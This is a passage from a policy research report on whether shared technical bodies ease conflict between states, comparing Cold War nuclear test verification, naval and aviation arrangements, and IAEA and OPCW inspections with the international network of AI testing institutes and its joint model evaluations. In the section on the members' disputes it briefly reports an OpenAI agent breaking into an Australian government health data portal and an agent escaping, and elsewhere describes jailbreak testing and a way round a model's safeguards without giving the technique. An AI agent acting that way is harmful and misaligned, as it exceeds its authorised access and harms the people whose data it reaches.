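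The governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the agreement of May 1988 under which each country exploded a bomb at its own test site while teams from both countries measured it with their own equipment. The Americans favoured a method that required them to be at the test site. They lowered a coaxial cable into the ground beside the bomb, and the shock wave destroyed the cable from the bottom up. Siegfried Hecker, who then directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explains in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that how fast the cable shortened revealed the yield.

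Hecker (2017) credits the experiment with helping to overcome an obstacle to the 1974 treaty, and the US Senate approved ratification in September 1990. Los Alamos National Laboratory traces its cooperation with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s to relationships that began in 1988.

van der Vink and Paine are less impressed with the official reason for the delay. They argue that the Reagan administration simply did not want more limits on testing, and exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic methods to avoid them. Paine worked for the same environmental group as Cochran, and it campaigned for a test ban, so this is not a neutral account. But the order of events supports it. Gorbachev's opening came almost three years before the joint experiment. The experiment gave two governments that were already moving towards an agreement a way to answer critics at home, which was worth having,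 but it did not make them want the agreement.

Bucknall and colleagues mention the experiment as a precedent for cooperation between AI rivals. In the nearest AI equivalent, American and Chinese institutes would each test the same model with their own tools, which could show whether their methods give the same results. Neither side would learn what other models its rival had, just as measuring an announced explosion could not reveal a secret one.

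### An accusation in 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. It must be ratified by 44 named countries, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. One of the Senate's objections was that a ban would be hard to verify in Russia and China, even though seismologists from all three countries had by then spent years designing a way to verify one.

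Although the nuclear test ban treaty is not in force, a preparatory organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs its monitoring network, which had 307 of a planned 337 facilities certified in February 2026. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea. The treaty and its network explain only part of this decline, since the Soviet Union and the United States had carried out their last announced tests before negotiations began.

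On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing, citing Russian and Chinese tests. The US energy secretary soon played this down. On 6 February 2026, a US official accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020.

The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that it had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The organization said it could not confidently assess their cause from its data alone.

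China's ambassador in Vienna quoted the first statement to rebut the accusation (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026). The United States supported its case with a recording from a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the same network.

The 1959 theory that a cavity can muffle a nuclear test is also being discussed again. The US government estimates that the explosion was equivalent to 10 tonnes of TNT if the bomb was packed tightly into rock. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, notes that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of at least 20 to 40, which would make the true yield 200 to 400 tonnes or more. It argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the experiments the treaty permits are much smaller. The second event could have been the cavity collapsing.

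The argument is partly circular, since the yield is only that large if there was a cavity. SWP itself and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) both call the evidence inconclusive. Newer methods can find weaker signals by comparing recordings with those of past events. But Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the network's threshold is too high to detect a weapon-sized explosion in a cavity.

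Inspectors at Lop Nur might find out more, but the treaty allows such visits only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by both the United States, which made the accusation, and China, which denies it. Neither has ratified, so both are blocking the procedure that could settle the dispute. The Biden administration had tried a voluntary substitute by inviting the other nuclear powers to observe the American test site in Nevada, but Russia and China declined.

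The network has still narrowed the dispute to explosions that are too small to identify from a distance. A government cannot plausibly accuse another of a secret 50-kiloton test, because dozens of countries would have the recordings. No country had openly resumed testing by October 2026, though this may owe as much to self-interest as to monitoring. SWP argues that the United States, which has the most data from past tests, would have the most to lose if everyone started again.

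### Warships at close quarters

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against two Soviet ships in two days. At a Moscow summit in 1972, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep their distance, use agreed signals and stop aiming weapons at the other side's ships. It also required officers from the two navies to meet every year to review incidents.

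The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail, which probably made it easier to accept. US Navy officials reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards. That is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because a navy decides for itself what counts as dangerous, and the two countries also signed their first agreement on limiting nuclear missiles that year, which may have eased tension too. The annual reviews are stronger evidence, because the navies continued them in the early 1980s after relations had worsened.

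The agreement worked better against accidents and reckless seamanship than against collisions that a government intended. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about whether the Americans had a legal right to be there.

The United States and China have held similar consultations since 1998, with a weaker record. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days while diplomats negotiated their release. The two militaries did not agree on detailed rules for encounters until 2014. In August 2022, China cancelled the maritime consultations because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

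The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to October 2023, more than in the entire previous decade. The increase began almost a year before the consultations were cancelled, so the cancellation cannot explain all of it. American commanders reported that the risky intercepts largely stopped after the US and Chinese presidents met in November 2023, but the consultations did not resume until April 2024. The leaders' decision seems to have reduced the risky intercepts first and then brought back the consultations.

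The consultations were regular again in 2026. The Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the two militaries met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how well each had followed the 2014 rules. The Shanghai meeting overlapped with a summit between the two presidents in Shenzhen, and the Chinese navy presented it as a way to carry out what the leaders had agreed. Chinese officials can also cancel these meetings when the leaders fall out, and did so in 2022.

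Arrangements between the United States and Russia have held up better. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, but the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the two countries still follow a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War. Their communication centres operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to reassure Russia that US forces were not preparing to attack it. China has very few such agreements with the United States.

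### Inspectors in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspired several proposals for an AI counterpart, can do much more than a standards committee. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure uranium and install cameras. Under a 2015 deal with six other countries, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and gave the inspectors extra access in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 because he objected to its terms. Iran then began exceeding the limits, and in 2021 it reduced the inspectors' access.

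In May 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about nine nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. On 12 June, the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Russia and China voted against. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the agency's inspectors left the country in early July.

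Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving the attackers a pretext. The finding is unlikely to have been the main cause of the attack, although the dates fit. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, after Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. Israel also attacked without proof from inspectors of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, according to remarks by the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, a few days into the war. The board's vote may have affected the timing or made the attack easier to defend to other governments.

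Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, which addressed what Fearon calls private information, but they could not establish what Iran would do with it in two years, which was a commitment problem. A government that fears a rival's future strength may find a precise measurement alarming, because it shows how little time is left. Inspections could reassure Israel only if they came with a stockpile limit that Israel expected to last, and the 2015 limits had collapsed.

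The war also destroyed much of the information that inspections had provided, and the agency could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement within months, after UN sanctions returned. By April 2026 there had been another war, which Trump said was necessary to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, AP reported.

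The inspections were useful, although they could not keep the United States in the 2015 deal. They gave governments a fairly accurate picture of Iran's nuclear program for years, and the deal could not have worked without them.

### Syria and the chemical weapons inspectors

In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syrian government forces. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the treaty that bans them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) worked with the UN to oversee the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by June 2014.

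This is the clearest of the five cases in which a technical body helped to avert a military threat. Washington and Moscow made the bargain, but they needed an organization they both trusted to carry it out, and one already existed. If they had needed to create one first, the bargain might well have failed.

The dispute then continued inside the OPCW. Chemical attacks resumed, and investigators working for the OPCW and the UN concluded that Syrian government forces were responsible for several of them, including a sarin attack in April 2017. Russia rejected the findings and vetoed the renewal of the investigation later that year. In June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia opposed the change and said it went beyond the treaty. In 2021, members suspended Syria's voting rights.

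The quarrel extended beyond votes. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers it accused of trying to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked next to its headquarters in The Hague.

The two sides still disagreed when the evidence improved, because Russia had an ally to protect. The United States also did not always wait for evidence. It struck a Syrian airbase three days after the April 2017 attack. A year later, it joined Britain and France in bombing Syrian sites before OPCW inspectors had reached Douma, where another attack had taken place.

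The OPCW nevertheless survived with Russia and the United States as members. After rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors back to look for weapons that the old government had hidden. The inspectors gained this access because the government changed, not because of their decade of findings, although they used those findings to decide where to start.

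### Two airliners

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Afterward, the United States and the Soviet Union both remained members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets technical rules for international flights.

ICAO investigated the crash and condemned the use of weapons against civil aircraft. In May 1984, its members voted unanimously to add a rule against this to the main aviation treaty. In 1985, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to set up direct communication between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific, who could then call each other if another airliner strayed.

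This is a good example of a technical fix for a misunderstanding, but it did not settle who was to blame. The Soviet Union secretly recovered and kept the aircraft's flight recorders. ICAO received the recordings only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and published a fuller report in 1993. A rule against shooting at airliners also could not prevent mistakes. In July 1988, an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

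In July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Pro-Russian forces were fighting the Ukrainian army there at the time. Russia denied responsibility and vetoed a proposed UN tribunal. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case before ICAO's council in 2022, and in May 2025 the council found that Russia had broken its obligations under the aviation treaty. Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice. Russia had lost its council seat in 2022 but remained a member of ICAO.

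The case gave two governments a lawful way to pursue a serious accusation, much as a WTO complaint does. It took three years and did not change Russia's position. Both governments also had other reasons not to retaliate with force, above all Russia's nuclear weapons.

Rivals stay in ICAO because airlines need common radio procedures, maps and safety rules, and a country that abandoned them would have trouble flying anywhere. The body's survival is therefore weak evidence that it lowers tension.

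### Did the science or the politics come first?

The order of events differs from case to case, and so does what happened to the technical work when relations got worse.

| Arrangement | What came first | What happened when relations were bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 Conference of Experts | Technical talks, to prepare for a treaty | Scientists split along national lines |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Technical work, by more than 17 years | It kept meeting |
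| Joint Verification Experiment | A political opening | Does not apply: relations were improving |
| US–Soviet naval reviews | Both together | They continued |
| US–China maritime consultations | Political decisions, at least since 2022 | China suspended them in 2022 |
| Inspections under the 2015 Iran deal | A political deal | Iran cut access |
| Removal of Syria's chemical weapons | A political deal | The OPCW survived, but its members split |
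| Civil aviation rules | A shared practical need | Rivals stayed in ICAO |

Where tension clearly fell, the political decision usually came before the technical work or at the same time. The main exception is the Group of Scientific Experts, whose technical work was ready before governments decided to negotiate. According to VERTIC, Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concluded that countries can do the technical groundwork before negotiations begin, or even without promising to negotiate. Governments could likewise work on verification methods for AI now, while they disagree about nearly everything else. But the seismologists had twenty years, during which the physics of an explosion did not change, whereas a method for testing frontier AI could be out of date before any government wanted to use it.

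The arrangements that lasted either required little of their members or provided something they needed every day. Seismologists could exchange earthquake data without revealing weapon designs, and airlines could not operate without ICAO's rules. Access to a rival's sensitive sites was much more fragile. Iran cut off access to its sites within weeks of being bombed, when other governments most wanted to know what was happening there. The access that would do most to prevent an AI-related military dispute, such as inspections of data centres, is fragile in the same way.

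*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and had a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It suggests that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. Another finds that rivals need more trust to share more complex safety technologies.

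AI capabilities are also harder to detect from abroad than nuclear tests. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Kazakhstan can record an explosion in China whether or not China cooperates. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal of what the model can do. A foreign institute can test a model that a company has released, but it needs the company's permission to test an unreleased one.

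## What has the AI testing network done, and do its members quarrel less?

Since 2024 the Network, a group of allies, has been working out how to measure AI models, much as the seismologists in Geneva spent years working out how to measure explosions before governments were ready to use their methods. Its record is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether governments that test AI together get along better, but it covers barely two years.

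### From Seoul to San Diego

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Before its first meeting, CSIS saw two advantages in it for the United States. Shared definitions could lower trade barriers, because a developer would not have to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten countries. Membership would also put American officials in the same body as the EU's AI Office, which was about to write a code of practice for companies that were almost all American. The first advantage is a reason to expect fewer disputes, while the second is about the United States getting a better result from them.

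The institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The US administration that took office two months later was less keen on the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year, a change that *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, published by FedScoop, describes as a pivot away from safety. The Network dropped "safety" from its own name in December. The UK government attributed the Network's new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but the new name probably also made it easier for the American institute to stay. The Network's work changed less than its name, because the joint tests had been about methods from the start.

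*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, suggested that joint funding could help the Network set up a secretariat. Britain's main task as coordinator in 2026 has been to turn the members' discussions into written guidance.

### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. One contained school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The American institute also ran a third, in 14 languages. Strong models already scored very highly on the first two, but this didn't matter much because the purpose was to test the institutes' own procedures.

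On the maths problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The three teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers and found that their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much the model could write before it was cut off, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The share of answers marked wrong fell from about 10% to about 4%, so roughly three in five of the model's apparent mistakes in Singapore's first run had come from the test.

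The teams' scores differed more on the reading test, and this time nobody had made an error. The United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it only basic ones.

Suppose the American and British governments both let hospitals use a model to summarize patients' records only if it scores at least 80 on this test, because a model that invents answers could harm someone. Llama passes under the American method but fails under the British one. Officials who saw only the scores might conclude that the American institute was lax, or that the British one wanted an excuse to keep out an American product. But the American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a hospital would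 get from a simple request. The governments could resolve the dispute only by agreeing on which of these to measure.

This pilot is the best real example of the common measurement described earlier. It was also an easy case because the three governments trusted one another enough to exchange their code, their experts met every week, and the model contained no secret information.

#### Ten languages

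Members presented the second exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the work, joined by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages from English to Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese ones on their own systems.

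One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though on privacy the English answers were worse than those in some other languages. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. This spared two members an awkward comparison, because one model came from the French company Mistral and the other, Gemma, from the American company Google.

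People in each participating country graded the answers, and so did a third AI model, the judge. The judge's grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages. Most often, they differed on answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One prompt, for example, was a question about whether someone could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The answer explained what such a test needs and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted it because it was factual and contained a warning. The human grader rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. An institute that relied on the judge would therefore rate the same model as safer than an institute that used human graders.

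Some of the differences came from the law. The Canadian team, which handled the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* did not work as a test of copyright infringement, because Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. Two institutes could therefore give the same answer opposite marks and both be right, even with a better benchmark.

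#### Agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. The Network published the results in July 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this exercise the largest the members had run.

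Singapore led one half of the work, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The agents passed far fewer tests than the chat models had in the earlier exercise, where some scores reached about 99%. They behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests, and the best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The models, topics and amounts of data were different, so the comparison shows little more than that the agents did worse. The automatic judges also did worse, disagreeing with people on 23% and 28% of cases, and they were too lenient in most languages.

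Britain led the other half, which tested hacking. The British, Australian and EU institutes gave two open models the same tasks and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random made one model perform worse but hardly affected the other. On 13–40% of the tasks they failed, the agents ran into faults in the computers set up for the test. The tasks were still solvable, but a government reading the results could have mistaken some of these faults for a lack of hacking ability.

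The United States belonged to the Network throughout but is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. The member with most of the frontier AI developers therefore took part in only the smallest of the three.

### What the members agreed

The eight points that members agreed in San Diego and published in February 2026 address several of these problems. Under these points, evaluators should say in advance why they are running a test and choose settings to suit that purpose. The settings depend on whether they want to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, the choice that had led to different American and British reading scores. Evaluators should also take account of different languages and cultures, check their results for faults, make their tests realistic, and estimate uncertainty. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, with enough detail for others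 to repeat it and headline findings that a non-specialist can follow.

UK AISI also lists five questions that the members left open: how flexible reporting templates should be, whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, and by then three institutes had written papers on these questions. Singapore's paper covers testing whole systems. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. According to UK AISI's summary, France's paper advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

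At the same time, the Network finished the guidance for independent evaluators described earlier. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which carries the Network's new initials, draws heavily on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. It tells evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgments on a sample of answers, which the second and third exercises had shown to be necessary. It does not cover how to interpret the results, so two governments could follow it fully, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe enough to allow. The members plan to work on agents next.

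The principles are voluntary, and the American government soon moved away from the one on openness. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that in June 2026 officials told the American institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Two months later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details of the new American framework for evaluating advanced models, which would leave allies without them.

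### The members' quarrels

Members have clashed openly over AI and digital policy at least four times since the Network launched, and the United States was on one side each time.

| Date | Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The US and the UK refuse to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI | Other countries sign without them |
| From February 2025 | The US objects to EU rules on technology companies, including AI rules | No general settlement |
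| June 2026 | The US bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | The US lifts the order after 18 days |
| September–October 2026 | The US asks developers to withhold new models from the UK's institute | The US reverses its request |

#### Europe's rules

About 60 countries, including France, Germany, India and China, signed the Paris declaration. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'* reports that the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against "excessive" regulation of AI. Network members presented their second joint test in Paris that same week.

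The wider American campaign was mostly about other digital laws. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. In December, the month the Network changed its name, the European Commission fined the social media company X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US government then barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law.

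In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's strictest requirements. American pressure may have contributed, but dozens of large European companies had also asked for a delay. A shared test could have done little to settle the dispute between the United States and Europe, because they disagreed about whether Europe should regulate American companies so heavily.

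#### The June order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. The order was an export control, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented.

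Allied governments objected, and Britain and the EU asked for exemptions. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. The EU had gained access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in Canada, France, the Netherlands and elsewhere called the episode a wake-up call.

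The US government allowed a limited group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos on 26 June, and withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable was back on general sale worldwide the next day. According to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic had by then strengthened the model's protection against jailbreaks. More than 100 American and allied security experts had signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end.

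This dispute was partly about how to measure the seriousness of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. The company examined the technique, judged that it exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and pointed out that other public models could find them too. The British institute had helped to test the safeguards before the launch. But the network's members had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was, and the guidance they finished in July excludes tests of safeguards.

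An agreed testing method might still have made no difference. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) traces American policy to several causes, including uncertainty about what the models can do, which a good test could reduce. It also mentions fear of China gaining access and distrust of the partnerships needed to develop the technology, and a test would not address either.

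#### Britain's access

The autumn dispute was about testing itself. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first such omission. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

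The US government reversed its policy in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, credited talks with Washington and a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes Narayan as cautioning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

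One recent incident might have become a fifth dispute. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal and accessed files. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that Australian officials disclosed this on 23 September. The incident resembles the earlier example of early warning, in which an agent escaped. The news reports do not describe Australia formally complaining to Washington, or the Network helping to inform either government.

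### Did the Network help?

None of the accounts of the June and autumn disputes describes the Network as helping to end them. Heads of government, ministers, companies and security experts did the arguing. The Network's members met in Seoul within days of the June order being lifted. UK AISI's summary of that meeting covers testing tools, agents and good practice, but not access to models.

An American tester who had worked with British colleagues may have privately spoken up for them in Washington, and nobody would have announced it. But Britain's working relationship with the American institute does not depend on the Network. In April 2024, seven months before the San Francisco meeting, the two agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. The British institute also has its own arrangements with the developers. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was one of only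 a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Most members of the Network had no such access.

The June order also allows a crude comparison. It applied to every foreign national, so a company from Japan, which belongs to the Network, fared no better than one from Switzerland, which does not. This was one decision by one government, so it is weak evidence about whether members quarrel less in general.

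Judging whether members quarrel less would require a comparison group of similar countries outside the Network, and a good one is hard to find. Germany and Italy are the only founding signatories without seats of their own, but the EU's seat partly represents them. An absence of serious disputes among members would also prove little, because they were already on good terms. At the average rate used earlier, nine states have nearly a 90% chance of no militarized dispute among themselves in any two-year period, whether or not their institutes test AI models together.

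A count of milder disputes would be no easier to interpret. There were few advanced models to argue about in 2023 and many more in 2026, so disputes over access could have increased even if the Network helped prevent some.

It would also be unfair to fault the Network for not settling disputes, because its members never gave it that job. Its founders described their institutes as "technical organisations", and it has no procedure for hearing complaints. It could plausibly prevent quarrels over conflicting test scores, and none has become public among its members. The shared methods may have helped, but no member seems yet to have banned another's model because of a test score, so there has been little to prevent.

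## What happens when the main rival is outside, and can direct US–China talks make up for it?

The Network's members can quarrel over access to a model without anyone fearing a war. Disputes between the United States and China are more dangerous, and China is not a member. If shared bodies ease tensions between their members, leaving China out may only mean that the United States and China miss that benefit. It could also make relations with China worse than they would have been without the Network.

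### How cooperation can hurt an outsider

Voeten gives a reason to take the more worrying possibility seriously. States that cooperate create gains and share them among themselves, which can put everyone else at a disadvantage.

Suppose ten countries each require a safety test that costs an AI developer $1 million, so a developer that sells in all ten pays $10 million. The ten governments then agree to accept one another's results. A developer from one of the ten now pays $1 million, but a developer from an eleventh country still pays $10 million. That $9 million disadvantage gives the eleventh country's government a new grievance.

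The Network's members haven't agreed to accept one another's test results, so this gap between members and outsiders doesn't exist yet. But CSIS hoped for this kind of agreement when it wrote that shared definitions could lower trade barriers, and an outsider has more to lose as the Network lowers those barriers among its members.

Voeten describes other ways outsiders can suffer. An organization's rules usually suit some states' ideologies better than others'. Members may also shield one another from sanctions or find it easier to act together against an outside state.

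Voeten finds two patterns that we should expect if this is right. Pairs of states whose memberships differed more had more conflict. Shared memberships went with fewer new disputes among pairs that included a major power, but not among neighbours or states with territorial disputes. Russett and colleagues had put neighbours and major powers into one sample, which may have hidden this difference.

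Shared membership looked useful for pairs like the United States and China, which are both major powers and share no border. It looks less promising for China and Japan, because they claim the same islands in the East China Sea. Admitting China to the Network might therefore help its relations with Washington more than those with Tokyo. As in the other membership studies, though, a selection effect could explain these correlations.

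In *Power Positions*, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Alexander Montgomery studied unequal positions among states from 1885 to 1992. They used social network analysis to sort states into clusters by their ties through international organizations. Two states belong in the same cluster if they have similar ties to the same third states, even if they have no ties to each other. They also compared states' prestige, which depends roughly on how well connected each state is.

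Conflict was more likely when a cluster contained many other states. Favouritism within a cluster and large gaps in prestige were both associated with less conflict. The prestige finding may be because poorly connected states expect little support, and so give way rather than lash out.

That is not reassuring about China, which is well connected as a member of the ITU, SC 42 and most of the other large bodies. The more relevant finding, about clusters, suggests that the danger would grow if AI bodies divided most of the world into two big camps. One body with ten members is too small to form such a camp, and it hardly changes a country's overall pattern of memberships.

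Space exploration is a rough precedent. China never took part in the International Space Station, and since 2011 a US law has largely barred NASA from working directly with China. China completed its own station in 2022, but it had planned one since 1992, so exclusion was not the original reason for building it. China is now planning a lunar base with Russia, while the United States has gathered its partners under a separate set of principles, the Artemis Accords. The two sides have rival projects and partners, but this has not led to a military clash.

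### Why China is outside

China signed the declaration on AI risks at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. But the Network grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU made in Seoul the following May, without China. The US government organized the first meeting and invited mostly allies.

China also had no obvious institute to send. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched only in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but it is an association of existing universities, laboratories and state research centres, not a new government agency with its own testing staff. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job so far had been to represent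 China in international discussions.

American law is another obstacle. In March 2025, the US government added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the association, to the Entity List, which had caused so much confusion when Huawei was added. American companies can share some technology with listed organizations when they write standards together, but it is not clear that a joint test of an AI model would qualify.

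### Should the Network admit China?

The best argument for admission is that the Network's members will test Chinese models anyway. Companies in many member countries use these models, which are cheap and often free to download. In September 2025, the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and judged them weaker and less secure than American ones. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

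Chinese officials had little reason to accept the evaluation, even if it was sound, because Chinese researchers had no part in choosing the tests and it came from the US government, while American companies compete with DeepSeek. When the American, British and Singaporean teams got different scores for one model, they exchanged code and found out why. The American institute has no such procedure with a Chinese one.

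Membership would also put Chinese and American testers in regular contact, which could be useful in an emergency. And it would remove one of China's reasons for favouring bodies that the United States doesn't belong to.

One argument against admitting the rival is that it could disrupt the Network's work. Members share code and records freely because they trust one another, and they might stop if a rival could learn from them. The Network also decides by general agreement, so any member that wanted to delay its work probably could. A 2004 study by Boehmer and colleagues also found that disagreement among major powers was associated with more disputes.

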